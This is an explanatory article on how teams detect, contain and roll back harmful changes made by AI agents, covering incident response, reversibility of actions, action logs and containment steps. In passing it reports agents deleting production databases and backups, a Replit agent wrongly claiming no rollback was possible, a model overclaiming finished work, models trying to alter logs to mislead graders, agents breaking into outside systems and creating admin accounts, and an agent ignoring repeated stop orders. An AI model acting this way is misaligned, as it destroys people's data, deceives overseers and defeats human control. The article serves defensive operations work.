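# Rolling back and responding to harmful software changes made by AI agents

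## AI agents that change software, and how teams recover from bad changes

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to run shell commands, query a database or send requests to a cloud provider. Software teams use agents to write code and to operate the systems it runs on, so an agent's mistake can take down a working service, just as an engineer's can. Most methods for repairing the damage are older than agents and come from operations engineers, who deal with outages, and security teams, who deal with break-ins.

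Suppose an online shop keeps two copies of its system. Customers use the production copy, and engineers try out changes on the staging copy, which holds made-up customers and orders. An engineer asks an agent to tidy up staging. The agent lists the servers and databases it can reach, which include production's because its password works on both copies. It then edits the checkout service's settings, deletes 3,000 customer records that look like test accounts, and runs the billing job to see whether everything still works, all in production. Checkout starts to fail, 3,000 real customers lose their accounts, and 40 people pay twice for the same order.

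The agent made four tool calls here. Listing the servers changed nothing. The other three calls had side effects, meaning lasting changes outside the agent, and the team has to treat each of them differently:

- **Checkout settings.** The team can use a rollback, which returns a system, or part of it, to an earlier recorded state. Engineers call that recorded state a checkpoint. If the same edit also closed a security hole, the team may prefer to fix forward, which means writing a new change that corrects the faulty line and keeps the rest.
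- **Customer records.** These need a restore: the team rebuilds the lost data from a backup, a snapshot or a log.
- **Double charges.** These took effect when the bank accepted them (the moment at which a change becomes durable or visible to others is the commit), and no earlier copy of the shop's database will return the money. The shop pays refunds instead. A refund is a compensation, a new action that offsets one that nobody can erase.

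Some side effects cannot be undone even that way. If the agent had posted the customers' home addresses on a public page, neither a refund nor a rollback would have made them private again.

### How operations teams handle a failed change

DevOps is the practice of having the same teams build software and run it. Site reliability engineering, or SRE, is a related discipline that began at Google over two decades ago. Teams in both traditions treat a harmful change as an incident and follow roughly the same steps: they detect the problem, assemble responders, mitigate the harm, diagnose the cause, repair it, and review the incident.

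*Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, advises teams to set alerts on symptoms that users notice, because a system's internal measurements are poor indicators of harm and lose their meaning when someone rebuilds the service. It makes an exception for hard limits, since a service that reaches one can go from no failures to total failure at once. In the shop, an alert on failed purchases would probably fire within minutes, but the deleted accounts might go unnoticed until customers complained.

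The alert goes to the engineer on call, who declares an incident and brings in other people. Google borrowed its incident response roles from the Incident Command System, which firefighters established in 1968 to manage wildfires. An incident commander coordinates, an operations lead works on the systems, and a communications lead keeps everyone else informed. Whoever declares the incident usually becomes commander and holds every role that nobody else has taken.

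A formal incident response can be worthwhile even for a faulty setting. Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter of its workbook for reliability engineers, describes a case in which a team did without one. In 2017 a bug in a new version of Google Assistant made the company's smart speakers fetch voice-recognition files 50 times more often than expected. A developer noticed the odd traffic on 22 May and halted the release at 25% of users. The team then blamed a different bug, raised the limit on requests and resumed the release. Over the weekend of 3 June, half of users' requests failed. Nobody had declared an incident, and the developers of the speakers and of the servers had misunderstood one another for days.

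After the immediate harm has stopped, the team looks for the cause by forming hypotheses and testing them. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* recommends starting with recent changes, because a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it. This requires a record of what changed and when. The team then removes the cause and writes a postmortem, which describes how the incident unfolded and what would prevent another. Crume and colleagues want postmortems to be blameless, meaning that the writers assume everyone involved meant well and look for faults in the systems, procedures and training.

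### Why mitigation comes before diagnosis

Mitigating a breakage means reducing its effect, whether or not anyone understands it. An essay that O'Reilly published with Google focuses on "generic" mitigations, which work on many kinds of outage. Rollback is the most common, but a team can also drain traffic away from a broken region, switch off optional features to reduce load, or block a single user whose requests are causing crashes.

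The essay proposes judging a response by its time to mitigation and leaving the full explanation for later, because an outage does the most harm while users can see it. Diagnosis can't be rushed, and the essay points out that engineers who could find faults easily would mostly not have introduced them. But a team can build a rollback button in advance and practise using it.

Google gives as an example an outage in Google Kubernetes Engine, a service that runs clusters of servers for customers. One morning, customers in Europe could not create new clusters. The first alert reached an engineer at 6:41. By 9:56 the responders had traced the problem to a corrupted software image, but they did not yet know how it had got there. They began rebuilding their programs to fetch the image from another location, and had to restart the build when it was 90% complete. Errors in Europe fell to zero at 12:11,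 after a colleague purged the corrupted copy from Google's own storage. Google believes that rolling every image back to a known good state would have ended the harm by 10:00, about two hours sooner.

That estimate comes from hindsight, and it assumes a rollback tool that the responders did not have. It also does not show that undoing the latest release is always the answer, since one of the engineers had already ruled out that day's release by comparing it with the timing of the alerts. The case does support a narrower claim, that responders need only know where a fault is to act on it.

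Teams still need to do some diagnosis before they mitigate. If a new release is causing errors and the team drains the first machine to receive it, the same errors will appear on the next machine half an hour later. Mitigation can also reassure people too early. In the smart-speaker case, it stopped the harm three times, but the fault kept returning until the team found the cause. Google concluded that, after the first mitigation, the team should have held the release until it found the cause.

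Mitigation sometimes means stopping the service. Google compares responders to pilots, who learn to fly the aeroplane first and troubleshoot second, but adds that freezing the whole system can be better than letting it run when a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery. The shop's engineers might reasonably take the site offline while records are still disappearing. They should save the logs as they do so, because a hasty repair can destroy evidence they need to diagnose the fault.

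### The same work in security terms

Security teams have their own names for these steps. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), usually called SP 800-61 revision 3. The 2012 edition described a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The new edition uses the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Nelson and colleagues explain that the old cycle suited 2012, when incidents were fairly rare and teams usually dealt with them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams cannot wait until the end to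 pass on what they have learned.

The older terms still appear within the new functions. Containment means preventing an incident from spreading. Eradication means removing what the attacker left behind or used to get in, such as malware or a breached account. Recovery means returning systems to normal operation, for instance by restoring clean backups. Nelson and colleagues map their functions only onto NIST's earlier phases, so the match with the operations steps is approximate.

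| Operations step | Nearest security term | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Detect | An alert fires on failed purchases |
| Assemble | Triage and coordination, within Respond | The engineer on call declares an incident |
| Mitigate | Containment, within Respond, and the urgent part of Recover | Halt the agent, cancel its password, roll back the checkout settings |
| Diagnose | Incident analysis, within Respond | Find out why one password opened both copies |
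| Repair | Eradication, within Respond, and the rest of Recover | Separate the passwords, restore the records, refund the charges |
| Review | Improvement, within Identify | Write the postmortem |

The word "mitigation" can mislead here because NIST and operations teams use it differently. NIST uses it to cover both containment and eradication. In operations, adding servers to an overloaded service counts as mitigation, even though this contains nothing and the underlying fault remains.

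Operations and security teams also restore systems in a different order. Operations teams are willing to restore a service before they know what went wrong. In security, Nelson and colleagues tell teams to fix the root causes before a restored system returns to production, and to check the backups for signs of compromise. This caution makes sense against an attacker, who could exploit the same vulnerability again. Security teams sometimes also delay containment to watch the intruder and gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues describe this tactic as dangerous and want teams to discuss it with the legal department first.

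An agent that does harm by accident has no more hostile purpose than a faulty release, but like an intruder, it may still be active when the team responds. If it still has the same task and credentials, it may redo the changes the team rolls back. The team therefore has to contain the agent before the rollback by halting it and cutting off its access.

It is less clear whether NIST's definition of an incident covers such a case. The definition requires harm or imminent harm to information or systems "without lawful authority", or a breach of law or security policy. Every example Nelson and colleagues list involves an attacker, whereas the shop's agent used a valid password. Google advises teams to write down beforehand what counts as an incident, and a team that uses agents would do well to include the agents' mistakes.

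### What is different when an agent makes the change

An agent's changes differ from those of a colleague or a script in four ways: the agent works quickly, can reach several systems in one task, uses borrowed credentials, and follows a plan that nobody wrote down beforehand. Ordinary automation is already fast and has much of the same reach and borrowed access, but it follows steps that someone wrote in advance.

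Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn in *AI in SRE*, a Google paper on the use of AI in operations, that an agent's failure can spread much faster than a human operator's and with a far larger blast radius (the set of systems, data and users that one change can harm). A deployment script can also put a bad setting on every server before anyone has read the first alert, so operations teams had rollback buttons long before they used agents.

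The shop's agent reached a settings file, a database and a payment service in a single task. Different people may maintain these systems, and each needs its own rollback method. A script can also cross such boundaries, but anyone can read it to see which systems it touches, whereas an agent may touch anything its permissions allow. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that an agent's blast radius depends on what it is actually able to do, which a warning in the prompt does not change. Telling the shop's agent to stay out of production would have been sensible, but it could still have used the password to get in.

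Running an agent under an engineer's own login can give it too much access. It also makes the agent's changes hard for a responder to separate from the engineer's, because the logs show the engineer's name for both. Scheduled jobs have long held broad standing permissions too, but usually under their own accounts. Papapanagiotou and colleagues rule out borrowed logins. They want each agent to have its own identity and to receive access on demand, limited to what the task needs, because otherwise "a single errant prompt" could bring down the systems that serve users worldwide.

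The main novelty is that an agent works without a written plan. It chooses each tool call based on the results so far, and the same request may produce a different sequence of calls tomorrow. If it misreads one result, it bases its later steps on a false picture of the system. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, calls this drift and gives the example of an agent that kept moving files into a folder it had failed to create. He doubts that an agent that has drifted should attempt the repair. Because no document lists what the agent did, responders have to reconstruct it from an action log, if the team kept one. This log records each call with its identity, arguments and result.

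An agent can improvise like a human engineer under pressure, but at the speed of a script. People type slowly, and a responder can ask them afterwards what they were trying to do. Teams developed the incident procedures above for people and scripts separately.

### What agents may touch

How much this matters to a team depends on how much access it gives its agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy. At L0, people investigate, approve and act. At L1, an agent investigates and a person does the rest. At L2, the agent can also carry out a change once a person has approved the plan. At L3, it acts without approval in narrow, well-defined situations. At L4, it handles a whole incident and reverses its own steps if they make things worse.

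One Google system intercepts alerts before they reach an engineer, spends about two minutes searching logs, measurements and recent changes, and attaches what it finds to the alert. It has read-only access. Another, called AI Operator, is allowed to take mitigating actions itself. Agents at Google must send such actions through a control layer that checks them first. For example, if an agent tries to drain a group of servers, the layer confirms that the remaining servers have enough capacity.

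In *Google's Gemini SRE Playbook*, Lee (2026) reports a middle arrangement from two Google engineers, in which the agent reads widely, acts within set limits, and waits for a person to approve every change to production. Lee wrote on a vendor's blog about a simulated incident, so this is better evidence of how engineers intend to use agents than of how they actually use them.

For practice outside Google, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the builders of 86 agent systems that were in production or in a pilot phase. Of these agents, 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The answers date from 2025, came partly through the researchers' own networks, and cover banking and other industries as well as software. Pan and colleagues warn against treating such figures as fixed prevalence estimates. A ten-step limit also gives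 little protection if the permissions are wrong, since the agent in the shop needed only four steps.

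## Which actions can be undone

The side effects of an agent fall into three classes, according to how much of the earlier state a team can get back.

A change is reversible if the team can restore exactly what was there before. For example, the team can turn an optional feature back on or remove three servers added to a cluster. A change is compensatable if the team can only offset it, as with the shop's refunds, which leave the original charges on customers' statements. Releasing a faulty software package is also compensatable, because the team can publish a corrected version and warn those who installed the bad one. A change is irreversible if the team can do neither, as when an agent discloses home addresses or deletes the only copy of a database.

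*Task-State Governance* (2026), a proposal for agents that operate programs through the screen, uses the same three classes. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, adds a class for actions that change nothing. It also counts an action as irreversible when compensation exists but costs too much, so the boundary is partly a matter of judgement. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for automated repair of cloud services, warns that even a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. Removing three servers from a busy cluster could cause an outage, even though one command adds them back.

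### How preparation changes the class

The same command can be reversible on one machine and irreversible on another. If an agent deletes a file that has no other copy, the team can't recover it. If the team copied the file beforehand, they can restore it but will lose any edits made since the copy.

*Parallax* (2026) describes a security design for agents in which the system saves a snapshot of the affected data before an agent overwrites or deletes a file, changes a setting or writes to a database. The stated aim is to make every action within the system's own domain reversible. This works only if the snapshot is complete and survives the accident. Snapshots can't undo sent e-mails or calls to other companies' services, so the design calls for a person to approve such irreversible actions in advance.

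Teams should work out for themselves whether an action can be undone, rather than ask the agent after an accident. Vanlightly recounts how a coding agent from Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back.

### Exact undo and what breaks it

Let s_before be the state of a system before the agent acts and s_after the state just afterwards. An exact undo is an operator U such that

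U(s_after) = s_before

Sometimes knowing what the agent did is enough to undo it. If the agent added three servers, removing three restores the original number, whatever it was. But if the agent set a timeout to 5 seconds, the old value might have been 30 or 60, and the system would now be in the same state either way. Undoing that change exactly requires a record of the old value.

A different problem arises when other people make legitimate changes, W, before anyone notices the error. The system is then in the state W(s_after). Restoring a snapshot brings back s_before and discards W. The team wants W(s_before), the state the system would have reached if the agent had done nothing. A selective undo, U, tries to reach this state by reversing only the agent's changes. When U and W touch unrelated data, their order does not matter, and U(W(s_after)) = W(s_before). When they touch the same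 data, someone has to decide which value to keep.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the whole file from a snapshot. In every test where a colleague had edited the file after the agent, this erased the colleague's work. The second restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs, and it left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. The test files were small and artificial, and nobody was writing to them during the rollback.

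Because s describes only the systems the team controls, it also leaves out some effects. If a warehouse program copied the wrong addresses overnight, correcting the shop's database does not correct the copy. Nor does it bring back a parcel that a clerk has already posted to one of those addresses. Waghmare and Sufi therefore set three conditions for exact restoration: the team has a full record of the prior state, it can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

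### A worked example with 500 records

Suppose an agent cleaning up phone numbers at 9:00 puts the wrong country code on 500 customer records. By the time the team finds the error at 15:00, support staff have correctly edited 40 of those records. They updated only the delivery address in 25 and corrected the phone number in the other 15.

The team could return the database to its state at 9:00, or undo only the agent's changes. They could undo those changes record by record, skipping any record that someone has edited since, or field by field, restoring the old phone number wherever the current number is still the one the agent wrote.

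| Records | Full rollback | Selective, by record | Selective, by field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 with no later edit | Old number restored | Old number restored | Old number restored |
| 25 with a new address | Old number restored, new address lost | New address kept, wrong number remains | Old number restored, new address kept |
| 15 with a corrected number | Correction lost | Correction kept | Correction kept |

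The field-by-field method gives the right result for all 500 records, but it needs a log of each old number and each number the agent wrote. The full rollback needs only a snapshot, but it discards everything else written to the database in those six hours, including new orders and new customers. Before the rollback, the team could copy out the 40 edits, if it can find them, and re-enter them by hand afterward.

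Even the field-by-field method can miss damage. If a clerk merged two accounts because the agent had given them the same phone number, restoring the phone field would not separate them. The method also leaves in place any change the agent made to a table that the log does not cover, whereas a full rollback removes it. I expect most teams to prefer the field-by-field method when they trust the log and a full rollback when they don't know how far the damage goes.

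### Rewind, repair, replay

It is possible to restore everything and then put the legitimate work back. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail system built to do this, to help human administrators recover from their own mistakes.

A program placed between the users and an ordinary mail server logged each request before the server handled it. The log recorded what the user intended, such as deleting a particular message, and not the resulting change on disk. Underneath the server, a storage system took regular snapshots. To recover from a fault, the operator would:

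1. rewind the whole server, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before the fault;
2. repair it in any way necessary, for example by correcting a spam filter that had been throwing away good mail;
3. replay the logged requests, so that the repaired server handled them properly.

Brown and Patterson restored the whole server so they would not have to know what a fault had corrupted. The operator could edit the log before replaying it. In the phone-number example, the team would rewind to 9:00, delete the agent's 500 edits from the log, and replay the day's other work, including the staff's 40 edits.

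Replay can change things that people have already seen. For example, a corrected spam filter might remove a message that someone read an hour ago. The system kept fingerprints of what it had shown each user and compared them with the replay's results. If a message had disappeared or changed, the system put a note in the mailbox to apologise and explain. If a replayed request needed a folder that no longer existed, the system created one inside a Lost&Found folder. Users might also have acted on what they read, for instance by deleting a message whose text the repair later changed. The design allowed the system to cancel such a deletion and let the user decide again.

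The system handled wrongly rejected mail differently, because a sender who learns that a message has failed may try something else. It told the sender at once that delivery had failed and that it would keep trying, but delayed the final rejection, typically for four hours, to give operators time to repair the fault. After sending the final rejection, it would not deliver the message during a replay.

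Apart from that delay, these measures mostly compensate for the original action rather than undo it, since people still remember what they read after a note appears in their mailbox. Brown and Patterson did not try to recall mail that had already gone out over the internet.

In a test with simulated traffic for 10,000 users, rewinding half an hour of activity took just under ten minutes. The storage device's own restore function took about eight seconds, but it destroyed later snapshots, so the operator could not have undone the restore. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original requests had arrived, so half an hour of peak traffic took roughly 23 minutes to replay. Storage was less of a problem, since a 120 GB disk could hold an estimated three weeks of logs.

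The experiments showed that the method's overhead was acceptable in 2003, but they did not test whether it helped people recover better, because no human operators took part. The method suits e-mail unusually well because 13 kinds of logged request covered most of what users do. An agent with a shell can take far more kinds of action. Rewinding the server would still remove the agent's changes to it, but would not undo the agent's effects on other companies' systems.

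### Memory, workflows and outside effects

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, distinguishes three operations that "rolling back an agent" can mean.

Undoing an agent's memory means correcting what it has stored. If the shop's agent saved a note that the 3,000 deleted customers were test accounts, the team has to remove the note and any summary based on it, or the agent may delete the customers again. Undoing a half-finished workflow means dealing with the steps that succeeded before one failed, usually with a saga, which pairs each step with a compensating step. Undoing an outside effect means reversing something that has already happened in another system, such as a payment.

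Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. Restoring the shop's agent to a checkpoint from before the billing job would not refund the 40 customers, and the agent might charge them again because it would have no record of running the job. Ding and colleagues discuss research on this failure, in which a restored agent resends its requests and duplicates irreversible effects. The remedy is to record outside effects separately from the checkpoint and give the restored agent the recorded result instead of letting it repeat the call.

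Ding and colleagues found little research on rollback. They collected 435 works, nearly all from January 2023 to June 2026, and labelled each with the stages of handling an agent's stored information that it covered, from writing and retrieval to deletion and rollback. Retrieval appeared in 269 works, but only 27 (about 6%) had any rollback mechanism, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

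The count combines all three operations, so it overstates how many works can undo an outside effect. Ding and colleagues treat 27 as an estimate that could be off by several works. When a second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the original labels, both labellers marked rollback in only 11 of the 19 works where at least one of them did. Many of the searches also targeted rollback and related subjects, which should have raised the number. The count covers research on agents with lasting memory, so readers cannot infer from it how many commercial products have a rollback button.

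### Classifying actions before permitting them

If an action's class determines how a team can recover from it, the team should know the class before the agent acts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that teams label actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable when they write their access rules. Non-compensable actions would need explicit permission. The last chance to stop an action cleanly is just before it commits, because after that the system can only compensate for its effects. Tallam tested the core of the rule-checking program, but not the full design with live agents. He acknowledges that existing software falls furthest short of the design on rollback.

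It is hard to label actions by how easily they can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi use a five-level scale from R0, for calls that only read, to R4, which includes disclosure to outsiders and any call the software does not recognise. They drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, 115 received R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Some of the disagreement was about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change. A tool's name is also not enough to determine its label. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can still call a function that changes data.

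The labels did not reduce the number of interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs and counted how often the software would have asked a person for approval. It would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule of asking before every write. This is partly because their system also watched for data leaving after the agent had read it, but the test still provides no evidence that classification reduces approval requests.

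### What any rollback requires

Any rollback needs a prior state to return to, a record of what changed, the authority to reverse the changes, an order in which to reverse them, and a test of whether the reversal worked.

A snapshot supplies the prior state, but the team also needs a record of changes to separate the agent's work from everyone else's. The permissions needed to undo the changes are easy to overlook. The team will normally have cancelled the agent's credentials by this point, so someone else must have write access to every system the agent changed. Tallam proposes that permission to take an action should include permission to compensate for it.

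Teams normally undo changes in reverse order. Suppose an agent renames a settings file and then edits it under the new name. If the team reverses the renaming first, the instruction to reverse the edit refers to a filename that no longer exists. The order does not matter when the changes do not depend on one another.

The test has to check more than the obvious result. Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented way of undoing a commit in Git, the program most developers use to track versions of code. When the commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo did not restore Git's record that a merge was in progress. They noticed because they had listed in advance which parts of the state they would compare. In another test, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it did before the agent acted, but it also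 deleted the other person's row. A team should therefore check that the agent's changes are gone and, separately, that everyone else's are still there.

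## Recording, detecting and stopping an agent's actions

To undo an agent's changes without undoing anyone else's, a team needs an exact list of what the agent did. It also has to notice the harm and stop the agent, because the agent will keep making changes until then.

### What the action log must hold

*Auditable Agents* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' actions, treats coverage and detail as separate measures of a log. If a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the arguments and the returned data, it covers the action but lacks the detail needed to reconstruct what happened.

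Here is a sample entry for the moment when the shop's agent changed the checkout settings:

| Field | Sample value | Use in a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:07 UTC | Puts the changes in order |
| Agent | tidy-agent-3 | Separates its changes from the engineer's |
| Acting for | Engineer 17 | Tells responders whom to ask |
| Session | 8140 | Finds the other calls in the same run |
| Model and prompt version | Model 5.2, prompt 14 | Finds other runs that may share the fault |
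| Task | Ticket 2210, "tidy up staging" | Shows whether the change belonged to the task |
| Tool and arguments | Set production checkout timeout to 5 seconds | Identifies the target and the new value |
| Prior value | 30 seconds | Gives the value to restore |
| Result | Success, settings now at version 88 | Confirms the change and exposes any later edit |

The identity fields get harder to fill in when one agent passes work to another. Tallam points out that existing permission systems usually keep only the most recent caller, so they lose track of the engineer who started the chain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a format for recording such calls, with the identities of both agents, the permissions used, the outcome, and an identifier for the call that triggered the current one. A responder can follow those identifiers back to the original request. The format has no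 field for the arguments, so a responder would still need the log of tool calls to find out which file an agent deleted.

The session and version fields let a team search for related damage. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of the security of open agent systems, also links each call to the agent's plan and the access token it used. With those links, responders could list every call that used a particular token after the plan changed.

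To restore a setting, a team needs the value that the agent overwrote. An auditor may not need this value, and it is easy to leave out of a log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, but does not list the overwritten value. The tool should read the old value and write the new one in a single transaction, so that nobody else can change the value in between. For a bulk deletion, the log entry can point to a snapshot instead of holding thousands of old records.

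*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), which describes reusable designs for agent software, has the logging code write one entry before each action and another when the action finishes or fails. If the program crashes in between, the team still knows that the agent attempted the action and can check whether it took effect.

A complete log is expensive to keep, and according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the links between actions are the most expensive part to record and search. The paper also warns that the log may contain personal data and access tokens that make it a target for thieves, and recommends redacting sensitive inputs. But a team can't restore a customer's phone number from a redacted entry, so it may have to keep old values in a separate encrypted store and put only a reference in the log.

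### Why the agent's own account is not enough

An agent's summary of its work comes from the same model that made the mistake. If the shop's agent mistook production for staging, its summary will probably describe a successful clean-up of staging. An agent can also be wrong about the repair, as the Replit agent was when it ruled out a rollback.

Jarmak reports tests of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an independent check found that it had solved only 44%. In her design, an agent can report that its work is ready for checking, but the work is marked complete only on the basis of independent evidence.

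Agents may also alter the record. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, about a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's own agents, found that the company's models had sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs and message logs to mislead automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

The software that carries out the tool calls should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to edit it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends storage that only accepts new entries, in which each entry carries a hash, or digital fingerprint, that links it to the previous one. Deleting or changing an entry then breaks the chain. An unbroken chain does not prove that the log is complete, because an agent that reaches a database without going through the logging software leaves no entry. To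 find these gaps, the team can compare the log with the database's own records.

### How teams notice the harm

Service alerts respond to symptoms such as failed purchases. They usually miss silent data corruption, since a customer record with the wrong country code loads as quickly as a correct one. They can also miss faulty security code in a program that otherwise runs normally.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents by how the interaction between people and agents failed. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. One agent, from the app-building company Lovable, wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications were released with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

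A team can also compare the actual state of its systems with a written description of the intended state. This would catch a checkout timeout of 5 seconds instead of the intended 30, unless the agent had also edited the description. Most customer data has no such description, because nobody writes down in advance what each phone number should be. The team can still check the data against general rules, for example by raising an alarm if the number of customers falls by 3,000 overnight.

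Checks on the agent's action stream examine the calls themselves, sometimes before they run. A simple rule could flag any production change in a task about staging. OpenAI is expanding a system in which monitors read its models' reasoning and actions. It estimates, with hindsight, that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July break-in. But such checks are weak at catching permitted calls that contain a wrong value. For example, updating a phone number is normal for a support agent, whichever country code it writes.

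Outsiders, such as customers and other companies, can notice harm that the team's own monitoring does not cover. But they see only the harm that reaches them, often after it has spread, and the team may leave their reports unread.

### Two detection timelines from 2026

Unusually exact dates are known for two incidents at OpenAI in which agents entered other organisations' systems during internal training or tests. The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the Medicare portal publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance.

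| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| The affected organisation learned of it | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's e-mail |
| OpenAI traced it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Longest possible delay before OpenAI knew | 9 days | 55 days |

In the Hugging Face case, an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the agents, but the company had earlier signs of trouble. An internal service failed on 4 July, and responders opened a security incident the next day after noticing unusual activity. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in a post that month that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two companies connected the events.

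The Medicare access took place on 18 June UTC, which was early on 19 June in eastern Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates OpenAI's e-mail to 10 September, about four weeks after the company recorded the incident. The e-mail went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

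OpenAI found the Medicare access by reviewing records of earlier agent runs. A company that deleted such records after 30 days would have had none left to search by August. Teams should therefore keep logs and snapshots for longer than they expect a fault to go unnoticed, although two incidents are too few to determine how long.

### How many changes accumulate

The number of changes a team has to review depends on how fast the agent writes and how long it keeps going after the first harmful write:

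changes to review = rate of writes × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose an agent makes 2 writes a second, the team detects the fault after 5 minutes, and stopping the agent takes 1 minute. If the team decides immediately to stop it, they have 2 × (300 + 60) = 720 writes to review. Ten minutes of discussion before deciding would add another 1,200.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. At 2 writes a second, an agent could make 7,200 changes in that hour before anyone began to stop it. Slowing the agent down helps as much as responding faster. In the original example, a limit of one write every ten seconds would reduce the 720 changes to 36.

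The formula counts all of the agent's writes, both harmful and harmless. The rate must include writes by every sub-agent, meaning any agent the first one started. The formula leaves out changes that people and other programs make because of the agent's errors.

A faster alert would not reduce the loss when a single call does all the damage, such as a write that deletes 3,000 customer records. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of these, the agent had high autonomy, meaning it led the task while people only delegated, approved or watched. One was the PocketOS case, in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

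Wang and colleagues warn that their counts cover publicly reported incidents and do not measure how often agents fail in use. The cases still show that some actions finish before anyone can respond. For those actions, the team has to rely on a check before the call or a backup that the agent cannot reach.

### Stopping the agent

Containment has five steps, in this order:

1. Pause the agent and all its sub-agents.
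2. Revoke their access tokens.
3. Remove their queued jobs and scheduled tasks without running them.
4. Freeze deployments.
5. Preserve the evidence.

The pause has to work from outside the agent's conversation, because an agent may carry on after someone tells it to stop. Wang and colleagues found 42 incidents in which an attempt to stop an agent, override it or hand over to a person failed to restore human control. Of these, 25 involved low autonomy, often a chatbot that continued after the user objected, and 17 involved high autonomy. In one high-autonomy incident, an agent began deleting e-mails from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 e-mails.

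Finding every copy of an agent can take days. OpenAI began stopping the relevant test runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. OpenAI is now building tools to halt runs for a particular agent, task or type of work.

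OpenAI describes a separate, smaller incident on 28 July that ended sooner. The UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers while testing OpenAI's models. It stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

Pausing a program does not cancel its passwords, so another copy could still use them. The team must also look for access that the agent gave itself. OpenAI's responders, for example, removed 22 administrator accounts that the company's models had created. If the team is unsure whether the agent is at fault, it can limit the agent to read-only access while investigating, which Tallam calls narrowing. Responders should keep their own credentials where the agent cannot reach them.

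Calls that the agent sent before the pause may still arrive. Jarmak describes a defence called fencing, in which the system numbers each assignment of a task and the database accepts only writes that carry the current number. When the team reassigns the task and raises the number, the database rejects late writes from the old agent. Fencing works only for systems that check the number.

Queued jobs can run long after the agent has stopped. If the shop's agent had scheduled the billing job to run again at midnight, pausing the agent at noon would not prevent a second round of double charges. A deployment pipeline might also release code that the agent merged an hour earlier. The freeze should cover colleagues' releases as well, because new changes make the fault harder to trace. The team needs an exception for its own repair.

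Preserving evidence is the last step, but the team has to avoid destroying it during the earlier ones. Pausing an agent keeps its working files and unfinished plan, whereas deleting its machine may erase both. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved, so they contacted Hugging Face, and the two teams then matched their findings.

### Why containment comes before rollback

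Suppose the shop's engineers restore the checkout timeout to 30 seconds while the agent is still running. The agent checks its work, finds that the timeout is not the 5 seconds it planned, and changes it again. It may make matters worse if it mistakes the restored value for a new fault and tries another fix. Likewise, after a database restore, the agent can delete the recovered records as soon as they reappear.

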